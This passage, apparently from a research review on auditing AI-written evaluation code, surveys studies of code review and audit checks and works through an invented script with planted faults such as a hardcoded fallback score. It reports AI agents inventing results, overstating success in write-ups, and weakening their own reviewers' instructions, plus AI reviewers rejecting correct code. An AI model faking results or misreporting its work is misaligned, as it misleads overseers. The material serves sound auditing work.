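ARATest detected all 553 faults that He and colleagues planted in tables from two papers. An AI judge with the same evidence identified 342, and one with a calculator identified 319. The researchers supplied the declarations in this test, so it doesn't measure how often a model would mistranslate a claim.

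The same library can test a claim on fresh runs, with control runs to confirm that the experiment responds to changes. He and colleagues tried this on MMD-FUSE, a statistical test for whether two samples differ, and found that the released code used a different setting from the one in the paper. With the paper's setting, the test detected a difference about 4 percentage points less often, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 5.3. They had decided in advance to ignore changes clearly below 5 points, but the interval extended beyond 5, so the result was inconclusive. An auditor can find such a mismatch by reading the code, but has to run the code to learn how much the mismatch matters.

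### Consistent but wrong

A paper, its code and its result files can agree with each other and all be wrong. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, created 74 faulty reports of scientific calculations. In 49, the report disagreed with the result file or the log, and in the other 25, the same wrong value appeared in all three. A program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent ones.

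An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually after working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where every file contained 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations. The programs were all small enough for a reader to work out the answers by hand, which is rarely possible with a trained model. For larger experiments, the auditor has to run the code again.

A rerun can reproduce a paper's score even if the experiment was flawed. The improvement that Codex failed to verify was a rise from 99.31 to 99.42 after twelve rounds of optimisation, and ReAgent matched the final score. AutoSOTA runs the evaluation after each change and keeps the version with the best score. If that evaluation uses the test data, some or all of the 0.11-point gain may be luck, just as it may be when only the best of several reruns is reported.

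Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not assess experimental design. To find out whether the gain is real, an auditor would have to compare the original and final versions on data not used in the twelve rounds, with several random seeds for each.

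## What human and AI reviewers catch

An audit that reruns the experiment needs a plan, the data and a working copy of the software. Most code gets only a code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it is added to the project. On a site such as GitHub, the reviewer sees the lines that a pull request adds or removes, the author's description and the results of any automated tests. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, describe a reviewer who checks that the change is logically correct, follows the project's standards and introduces no new risks, but they don't list rerunning an experiment among the steps.

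Suppose an agent submits the faulty version of the overlap check for method A. The pull request changes one line:

```diff
-test_ids = {row["id"] for row in test}
+test_ids = {row["id"] for row in test} - train_ids
```

The change is described as "Remove duplicates before the overlap check", and all tests pass. To find the fault, the reviewer has to read the two unchanged lines below the change and work out that the assertion can no longer fail.

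### What reviewers comment on

In 1976, Fagan introduced formal inspections at IBM, in which a small team with assigned roles met to go through the code. Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing in some cases, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). Most projects have since switched to a lighter, faster kind of review, which each reviewer does alone.

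Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied this lighter kind of review at Microsoft. Of the 873 programmers they surveyed, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But of the 570 review comments Bacchelli and Bird classified, only 14% were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making code more readable. Most of the 78 comments on defects pointed out small logical errors, and only three concerned exception handling, where silent fallbacks occur. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that roughly 75% of comments in the classic studies were about readability, naming and structure.

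The interviews suggest that the share of comments about defects was low because reviewers struggled to understand the changes, although the code may also have had few defects. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other goal of review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer. Reviewers often talked to the author in person. That is harder when the author is an agent whose session has ended, and the person who instructed it may not know why it wrote a particular line.

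### Twice as many pull requests

Agents also give reviewers more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that in June 2025 set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

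The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up the difference mostly with automatic reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review that includes a person's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
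| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully.

Other projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from prominent AI developers and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for those with no trace of AI, so AI authorship cannot explain the whole decline.

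When people do review AI-written code, they seem to give it at least as much attention as human-written code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review.

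### Why reverts would not reveal an unchecked claim

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong. At the company with the doubling target, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss many defects.

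The revert rate is even less informative about unchecked claims, because people only revert a change after noticing a problem. A broken payment page soon brings complaints, but a script that wrongly prints "Method A reaches 87% on unseen data" gives the team the result it was hoping for. People may be more likely to revert the sound version of the overlap check, because it stops the script when the data overlap, and a colleague in a hurry might blame the new assertion.

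The revert rate could therefore have stayed flat whether the merged code contained few unchecked claims or many. To estimate how many there are, a company could run a random sample of its merged evaluation scripts, once without the data file and once with shuffled labels, and count the scripts that still report a good score.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports what expert reviewers find in code that has already passed its tests. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench problems and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. Of the AI-written pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which submissions were written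 by AI.

The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore divided the merge rates for AI-written code by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that had passed the tests.

With only 47 human fixes, the 68% could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. Across that range, the adjusted merge rate for AI-written code would be roughly 40% to 65%, which still leaves many rejections.

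The maintainers rejected some pull requests because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejected half includes code that worked. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old.

The maintainers could not run the tests, so they found functional faults mostly by reading the code. They knew their projects well, an advantage that few readers of a new evaluation script have.

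Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

These answers describe what reviewers believe they do. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A team may therefore gain more from asking agents for simpler changes than from labelling them as AI-written.

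### How often AI reviewers are wrong

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13% to 23% had it generate review comments autonomously. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance increased the number of minor issues reviewers reported, but not the number of serious defects.

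Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often AI reviewers reach the wrong verdict. They collected more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. Five models had to decide whether each solution met the written requirement, without running it. The short prompt asked only for a yes or no. The long prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version whenever the answer was no. These are the results on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks:

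| Model | Correct code rejected, short prompt | Correct code rejected, long prompt | Faulty code accepted, short prompt | Faulty code accepted, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 17% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 7% | 5% |

The long prompt made all five models accept less faulty code on this benchmark, but also reject much more correct code. On QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms, several models also accepted a lot of faulty code. Mistral accepted the most, at 40% with the short prompt.

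Like the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the long prompt would raise mostly false alarms if faults were rare. If one function in ten were faulty, fewer than one in four of its rejections would be right. A programmer who followed its advice would spend most of the time repairing code that already worked.

The models' explanations do not reliably separate real faults from imagined ones. In 48% of the false rejections, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would expose the supposed error. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Even when a model correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval function, its explanation matched the actual type of bug only 44% to 65% of the time, depending on the model.

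The models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The tasks were also easier to judge than evaluation code, because each was a short function with a clear requirement. In a whole project, the fault may be in a shell script that the reviewer never opens. Models that compared papers with their code in SciCoQA missed more than half of the real mismatches, so an AI reviewer can be too strict with a small function and too lenient with a large project.

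Khan and colleagues found that benchmarks for AI reviewers rarely run the code. A benchmark that instead compares a model's comments with people's could reward the model for the same attention to style that Bacchelli and Bird saw in reviewers at Microsoft.

### Persuasive write-ups

Greenblatt, who described apparent-success-seeking, has also written about using AI reviewers on long and difficult projects, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On fairly simple work, a separate reviewer told to distrust existing descriptions gave a reasonable picture of the work. On harder work, agents' write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that the agents had achieved things they had not. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

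Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when they weren't told to look for it and what form it might take. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, because runs that cheated and overstated their results looked better despite achieving less.

These are one researcher's observations, without counts or a comparison group. Greenblatt also notes that the tasks were unusually hard and difficult to check, which probably made the problems more common than in everyday programming.

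### Two cases in which checking worked

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found more honest behaviour in two case studies. They took the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days and $3,000 of model use to produce its own paper. A coordinating agent could delegate work to subagents and had instructions to double-check what they reported.

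The researchers read the logs and found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. The coordinator had caught all five, so none reached the final papers. The agents also withdrew attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. One found that its paper's main claim failed when it gave a rival method the same training budget. The other had a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, but it checked the statistics and found an error.

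The coordinator caught all five known misreports, which is encouraging, but five cases are too few to estimate its catch rate precisely. A coordinator that catches 60% of misreports would still catch all five about 8% of the time. The count also excludes any misreport that both the coordinator and the researchers missed. The study had no comparison run without the instruction to double-check, so it cannot show how much the instruction helped.

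The same agents made poor use of reviews of their papers. A subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the criticisms the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers.

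The human experts also rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't show that the AI reviewer could recognise quality, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same verdicts. The false rejections in Jin and Chen's experiment make this a serious possibility.

Greenblatt's experience and the case studies are compatible. The coordinator checked specific results it could trace to files, whereas Greenblatt's reviewers often had to judge whether a large project had succeeded. The models and instructions also differed.

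### Conditions that help

The coordinator did not write the subagents' reports, and Greenblatt's more reliable reviews also came from a separate instance of the model. Neither case includes a comparison with agents reviewing their own work, so the benefit of a separate reviewer has been reported but not measured. A person should choose the reviewer's instructions, since an agent may ask for a mild review. The disagreements between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 over the integrity of the same papers suggest that a different model may notice different problems.

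The security research on fabricated comments gives some empirical support for withholding the author's account from the reviewer. It studied comments in the code rather than an agent's final summary, but Greenblatt's experience suggests that withholding the summary would help too. The reviewer still needs the author's claims, but not the arguments for them.

The advice to tell reviewers which faults to look for rests only on Greenblatt's experience. It could also increase false alarms, because a reviewer with a list of faults may report one that is not there. Reviewers should therefore have to demonstrate each fault they report.

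Running the code has the strongest measured support. Jin and Chen added a program that ran each function a model had rejected, and the model's proposed correction, on the same tests. It overturned the rejection if the original passed and the correction either behaved identically or failed. On HumanEval, this cut the average share of correct functions rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the average share of faulty functions accepted rose only from about 3.7% to 4.6%.

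The program had an advantage over a reviewer of new code because its tests included the benchmark's own, which correct solutions pass by design. A reviewer of evaluation code would have to rely instead on checks such as control runs and hand-calculated values.

A request to an AI reviewer could combine all four conditions:

```text
Another agent wrote this code. I have removed its comments and summary.
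For each claim in claims.txt, name the step that would have printed
something different if the claim were false. If there is none, say so.
Look for typed-in results, default values after errors, test data used
in training, and tests that take their expected value from the code.
Run the code in this copy of the project. For every fault you report,
give a command that demonstrates it.
```

The last sentence guards against the vague accusations of faulty logic that were common among the false rejections. For example, if the reviewer reports that the overlap check cannot fail, its command might run the script on data that share messages and show that the script still prints its sentence. The auditor can then repeat the command without trusting either agent.

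The auditor should also give the reviewer a script that is known to be sound. If the reviewer rejects that script too, its objections to the agent's code are weak evidence until the auditor has reproduced them.

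## A worked audit of one evaluation script

The script below is an invented example. It tests method A on customer messages, half of which are labeled "complaint", and prints a sentence for a report: "Method A reaches 87%, mean of 5 seeds, no data overlap". The data file holds 5,000 messages, and the method is in a separate file, `method_a.py`.

```python
# evaluate.py, an invented example
import json
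import pandas as pd
from method_a import train

def load_split(path):
    """Load the messages. Verified: no overlap between training and test."""
    data = pd.read_csv(path)
    return data[:4000], data[4000:]

def accuracy(answers, truth):
    return sum(a == t for a, t in zip(answers, truth)) / len(truth)

def predict(model, text):
    if "order 4471" in text:
        return "complaint"
    return model.predict(text)

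def run(seed):
    try:
        train_set, test_set = load_split("messages.csv")
        model = train(train_set, seed)
        answers = [predict(model, text) for text in test_set["text"]]
        return accuracy(answers, test_set["label"])
    except Exception:
        return 0.87

def test_accuracy():
    answers, truth = ["yes", "no", "no"], ["yes", "no", "yes"]
    expected = accuracy(answers, truth)
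    assert accuracy(answers, truth) == expected

if __name__ == "__main__":
    scores = [run(seed) for seed in range(5)]
    with open("results.json", "w") as f:
        json.dump(scores, f)
    print(f"Method A reaches {scores[0]:.0%}, mean of {len(scores)} seeds, no data overlap")
```

The script has five faults. It returns 0.87 after any error, gives a fixed answer to one known test message, tests `accuracy` against itself, describes an overlap check that does not exist, and prints one seed's score as the mean.

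An auditor who knows none of this can work through eight checks, roughly from quickest to slowest. Method A trains in seconds, so the check that shuffles the labels is quick here. If training took days, that check should come near the end. The auditor makes a fresh copy of the project for each check and saves the command and output behind every finding. *TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, similarly requires its AI auditor to support each claim with evidence, such as a script that reproduces the problem or the exact line of code.

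### Reading and searching

The auditor first splits the printed sentence into claims and looks for a line that could contradict each one.

| Claim | Line that could contradict it |
|---|---|
| Method A gave the answers | Line 17, which calls the method |
| It got 87% right | Line 24, which counts the right answers |
| The 87% is a mean | None, because line 37 prints `scores[0]` |
| There were five seeds | Line 37, which prints the number of scores |
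| The data do not overlap | None, because only the docstring mentions overlap |

Two claims have no support, so the auditor writes the missing overlap check:

```python
from evaluate import load_split
train_set, test_set = load_split("messages.csv")
print(test_set["text"].isin(train_set["text"]).sum(), "of", len(test_set))
```

```text
60 of 1000
```

Sixty test messages also appear in the training data, so the overlap claim is false as well as unchecked. The list does not reveal the problem with the error handler, because line 24 does count correct answers whenever the script reaches it. The list also leaves out the unit test, because it covers only the printed sentence.

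Next, the auditor searches for error handlers, decimal numbers and fixed text that the code looks for in a message.

```bash
grep -nE 'except|[0-9]\.[0-9]|"[^"]+" in' evaluate.py
```

```text
15:    if "order 4471" in text:
25:    except Exception:
26:        return 0.87
```

This takes seconds and finds both the special case and the default value, which matches the number in the report. It does not show whether either affected the reported run.

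Broad error handlers deserve particular attention in AI-written code. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) ran a rule-based scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. It flagged 263 exception-handling failures in the AI files and 185 in the human-written files. Among the Python files, it flagged 0.293 serious problems of all kinds per AI file and 0.129 per human-written file. The scanner matches suspicious patterns, so some of the code it flagged may be deliberate and harmless.

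Parris also gave an AI model three files and the same checklist. In two of the files, the model marked as passed all 15 checks that the scanner had marked as failed. Nobody established which was right, but a search command has the advantage of giving the same result every time.

### Removing the data and shuffling the labels

The auditor now hides the data file and runs the script.

```bash
mv messages.csv hidden.csv
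python evaluate.py
```

```text
Method A reaches 87%, mean of 5 seeds, no data overlap
```

The error handler can therefore produce the whole sentence without any data, but the auditor still does not know whether it did so in the reported run. The output also does not prove that the docstring is false. There was nothing to compare, but if a real overlap check had raised an error, the handler would have hidden that too.

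The next check is a control run with shuffled labels.

```python
data = pd.read_csv("messages.csv")
data["label"] = data["label"].sample(frac=1, random_state=7).to_numpy()
data.to_csv("messages.csv", index=False)
```

The `to_numpy()` call is easy to forget. Without it, pandas matches each label to its original row and undoes the shuffle, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the scores do not depend on the labels. After a correct shuffle, the script prints the sentence below and saves the five scores under it.

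```text
Method A reaches 87%, mean of 5 seeds, no data overlap
[0.87, 0.489, 0.512, 0.503, 0.494]
```

Four scores are within 1.2 points of 50%, which is normal for 1,000 test messages, where the standard error is 1.6 points. The score for seed 0 is still exactly 0.87. The auditor therefore calls `train` with seed 0 outside the error handler:

```text
ValueError: seed must be 1 or higher
```

Seed 0 can never run, so the 87% in the report came from line 26. The shuffle also shows that the reported mean is false, since these five scores do not average 87%.

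The auditor shuffled the labels in the data file, so method A was trained on the shuffled labels as well as scored on them. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends this over shuffling only the labels used for scoring, but predicts that the two approaches will usually give similar results. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who do not program, also recommends retraining.

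With less data, a single shuffle can be misleading. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests of models that classify patients from recordings of brain activity. One model distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with a score of 0.836, which fell to an average of 0.503 over 100 shuffles. Another scored 0.670 at distinguishing two kinds of dementia, but the reported p-value of 0.099 means that nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well.

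The same paper warns that these tests do not rule out every kind of leakage. The 60 copied messages are an example of leakage that the shuffle misses. Each copy is a separate row with its own shuffled label, so memorising one copy does not help the model predict the other's label. The shuffle would have revealed the overlap if the same rows had been in both sets, which would happen if line 9 returned `data[3900:]` for testing.

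### Changing the metric and the messages

To find out whether the unit test can fail, the auditor makes one mutant by hand, changing `accuracy` to count wrong answers instead of right ones.

```bash
sed -i 's/a == t/a != t/' evaluate.py
pytest -q evaluate.py
```

```text
1 passed
```

The test is self-referential, so it still passes. The original `accuracy` happens to be correct on this test, returning 2/3 when two of the three answers are right.

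The auditor then tries new inputs, made by slightly changing the existing test messages. These work better than two hundred newly written messages, which would probably miss the special case because none of them would mention order 4471. The code below replaces every order number, which should rarely affect whether a message is a complaint.

```python
import re
from evaluate import load_split, predict
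from method_a import train

train_set, test_set = load_split("messages.csv")
model = train(train_set, 1)
for text in test_set["text"]:
    changed = re.sub(r"order \d+", "order 1234", text)
    before, after = predict(model, text), predict(model, changed)
    if before != after:
        print(before, "->", after, "|", text)
```

```text
complaint -> not a complaint | Any news on order 4471?
```

Only one answer changes. The special case adds at most 0.1 points to the score, so the auditor would not have noticed it in the total. This check does not cover the error handler or the unit test, and it would miss a special case triggered by something other than an order number.

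### Tracing the 87% and running everything again

The original result file contains five scores:

```text
[0.87, 0.846, 0.852, 0.838, 0.844]
```

The 87% is the score recorded for seed 0, while the mean of all five scores is 85.0%. Correcting the report to 85.0% would still be wrong, because seed 0 failed and its score is the default value. The four real scores average 84.5%. The file does not record the failure, so the auditor has to trace each number to a run, not just to a file.

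Salunkhe and colleagues required this when they graded agents' attempts to reproduce papers. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successful reproductions, but the AI grader confirmed only 10 of its runs. In nine of the study's 400 attempts, the main failure was that the agent repeated a number from the released files.

For the last check, the auditor downloads the project to a clean machine, installs the listed packages and runs the script unchanged.

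```text
Method A reaches 87%, mean of 5 seeds, no data overlap
```

The rerun reproduces the sentence because seed 0 fails in the same way. The other four scores also match the saved file, so the results are not out of date. But the rerun, the most resource-intensive check, has found none of the five faults. Shen and colleagues saw the same limitation in their audit of real repositories.

AI-written projects often fail to start on a clean machine. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had three agents each write 50 Python projects and list the packages they needed. On the first attempt, 88% of Codex's projects, 86% of Claude's and 32% of Gemini's ran. On average, the lists named only 71% of the packages that the working programs loaded. Python's installer usually adds the rest, but it may choose different versions next month. A missing package normally stops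 a script, which is easy to notice. In this script, the error handler would report another 87% instead of the failure if `method_a.py` loaded the package only when training began.

The auditor also has to decide how closely the old and new numbers must agree. Dong found that rerunning the code missed four planted faults in results close to zero, because the comparison ignored very small differences. By default, NumPy's `allclose` allows an absolute difference of 10⁻⁸, so it would accept 2 × 10⁻⁹ in place of 2 × 10⁻¹², which is a thousand times smaller.

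### Which check found which fault

| Check | Default of 0.87 | Special case | Self-referential test | False docstring | One seed as the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the claims | – | – | – | **Found** | **Found** |
| Search the code | **Found** | **Found** | – | – | – |
| Remove the data | **Found** | – | – | – | – |
| Shuffle the labels | **Found** | – | – | – | **Found** |
| Change the metric | – | – | **Found** | – | – |
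| Change the messages | – | **Found** | – | – | – |
| Trace the 87% | – | – | – | – | **Found** |
| Rerun from a clean copy | – | – | – | – | – |

No single check finds more than two of the five faults. Listing the claims, searching the code and changing the metric would together have found them all in a few minutes, but only because the agent's faults were obvious. If the 0.87 had been in a settings file, the auditor would have needed to remove the data or shuffle the labels to find it.

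Dong's work on scientific data shows how different checks can complement each other. Dong planted one fault, such as mixed units or duplicated rows, in each of 140 small tables. A program with fixed rules flagged 92 of them and an AI auditor flagged 65, but together they flagged 112. The AI caught some values that made no physical sense, but it missed the duplicated rows in all 20 tables that had them. It also flagged 4 of 140 sound tables, while the program flagged none.

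### When there are too many claims

A long report may contain hundreds of claims, too many to audit this thoroughly. The auditor can check a random sample instead. If a share p of the claims is unsupported, each random check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a supported claim. The probability that all n checks do so is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one unsupported claim is

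1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To find at least one with probability d, the auditor needs

n ≥ log(1 − d) / log(1 − p).

For p = 10%, the formula gives 21.9 checks for a 90% chance and 28.4 for a 95% chance, which round up to 22 and 29. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) applies the same formula to sampling by the US food safety inspectorate.

| Share of claims unsupported | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
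|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

The formula slightly understates the chance of finding an unsupported claim in a short report, because the auditor does not check the same claim twice. If 10 of 100 claims are unsupported, 22 checks would find at least one of them about 93% of the time.

If 29 checks find no unsupported claims, the auditor can say only that they would probably have found at least one if 10% or more of the claims were unsupported. This assumes that a check always detects an unsupported claim. If checks detect only half of them, a 10% share is as hard to find as a 5% share would be with perfect detection, and the auditor needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

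Financial auditors have rules for both problems. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, warns that an unsuitable procedure can miss an error even if the auditor applies it to every item. For example, confirming the debts recorded in a company's books cannot reveal unrecorded ones. Similarly, a sample of reported results cannot reveal runs that the report left out, so the auditor has to sample those from the logs.

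Under the standard, auditors should also examine an item individually if they cannot justify the risk of leaving it out of the sample. Headline claims fall into this category because an error in one makes the report's main conclusion wrong, while an error in a minor figure may change little. In a report with 400 claims, 29 random checks have only about a 7% chance of including any particular claim. The auditor should therefore check every headline claim in full and sample the rest.

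When the auditor cannot check a sampled claim because its log is missing, replacing it with an easier claim would bias the sample. Following the PCAOB's approach, the auditor should ask whether the conclusion would change if the claim were unsupported and, if so, look for other evidence. The cause of an error also matters, because a copying mistake may be isolated, whereas a default value like the one on line 26 could affect every number the script produced.

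### The corrected script

```python
# evaluate.py, corrected
import json
from statistics import mean
import pandas as pd
from method_a import train

def load_split(path):
    """Load the messages and drop test messages that are also in training."""
    data = pd.read_csv(path)
    train_set, test_set = data[:4000], data[4000:]
    return train_set, test_set[~test_set["text"].isin(train_set["text"])]

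def accuracy(answers, truth):
    return sum(a == t for a, t in zip(answers, truth)) / len(truth)

def run(train_set, test_set, seed):
    model = train(train_set, seed)
    answers = [model.predict(text) for text in test_set["text"]]
    return accuracy(answers, test_set["label"])

def test_accuracy():
    answers, truth = ["yes", "no", "no", "yes"], ["yes", "no", "yes", "yes"]
    assert accuracy(answers, truth) == 0.75  # 3 of 4, counted by hand

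if __name__ == "__main__":
    train_set, test_set = load_split("messages.csv")
    shared = set(train_set["text"]) & set(test_set["text"])
    if shared:
        raise ValueError(f"{len(shared)} messages are in both sets")
    scores = {seed: run(train_set, test_set, seed) for seed in range(1, 6)}
    with open("results.json", "w") as f:
        json.dump(scores, f)
    print(f"Method A averages {mean(scores.values()):.1%} over {len(scores)} seeds "
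          f"on {len(test_set)} messages with no exact copy in training")
```

```text
Method A averages 83.3% over 5 seeds on 940 messages with no exact copy in training
```

The overlap check examines the same two sets that the script uses for training and scoring. To confirm that the check can fail, the auditor deletes the filter in `load_split`, and the script stops with the error "60 messages are in both sets". The new sentence mentions only exact copies because a reworded copy would pass the check.

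The score is 3.7 points lower than the reported 87%, mostly because the 87% was never measured. Most of the remaining difference came from the 60 copied messages, which method A had answered correctly in every run.

### A sixth fault

The corrected script passes all eight checks, but its score still doesn't measure how well method A recognises complaints. The company created the label column from its refund records, so "complaint" means that the customer later received a refund. The output of an earlier check contained a clue. Method A had classified the polite question "Any news on order 4471?" as "not a complaint", and the special case changed that answer to match the label.

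The checks missed this because they all treat the labels as correct. To test the labels, somebody has to read the messages. Suppose a colleague reads 100 random test messages without seeing their labels and disagrees with 20 of the labels. If that share holds for all 940 messages, method A's agreement with a human reader could range from about 63% to 97%. It would be lowest if method A's errors and the wrong labels fell on different messages (100 − 16.7 − 20), and highest if every supposed error by method A were a wrong label (100 − 20 + 16.7).

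Published benchmarks can have the same problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank AI models. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy rankings were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests, so BBQ accuracy may partly measure reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly every paper had at least one weakness affecting whether its benchmark measured what it was meant to.

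The team can have people label the test messages and rerun the script. Otherwise, it should keep the score and change the sentence to "Method A predicts refunds with 83.3% accuracy."
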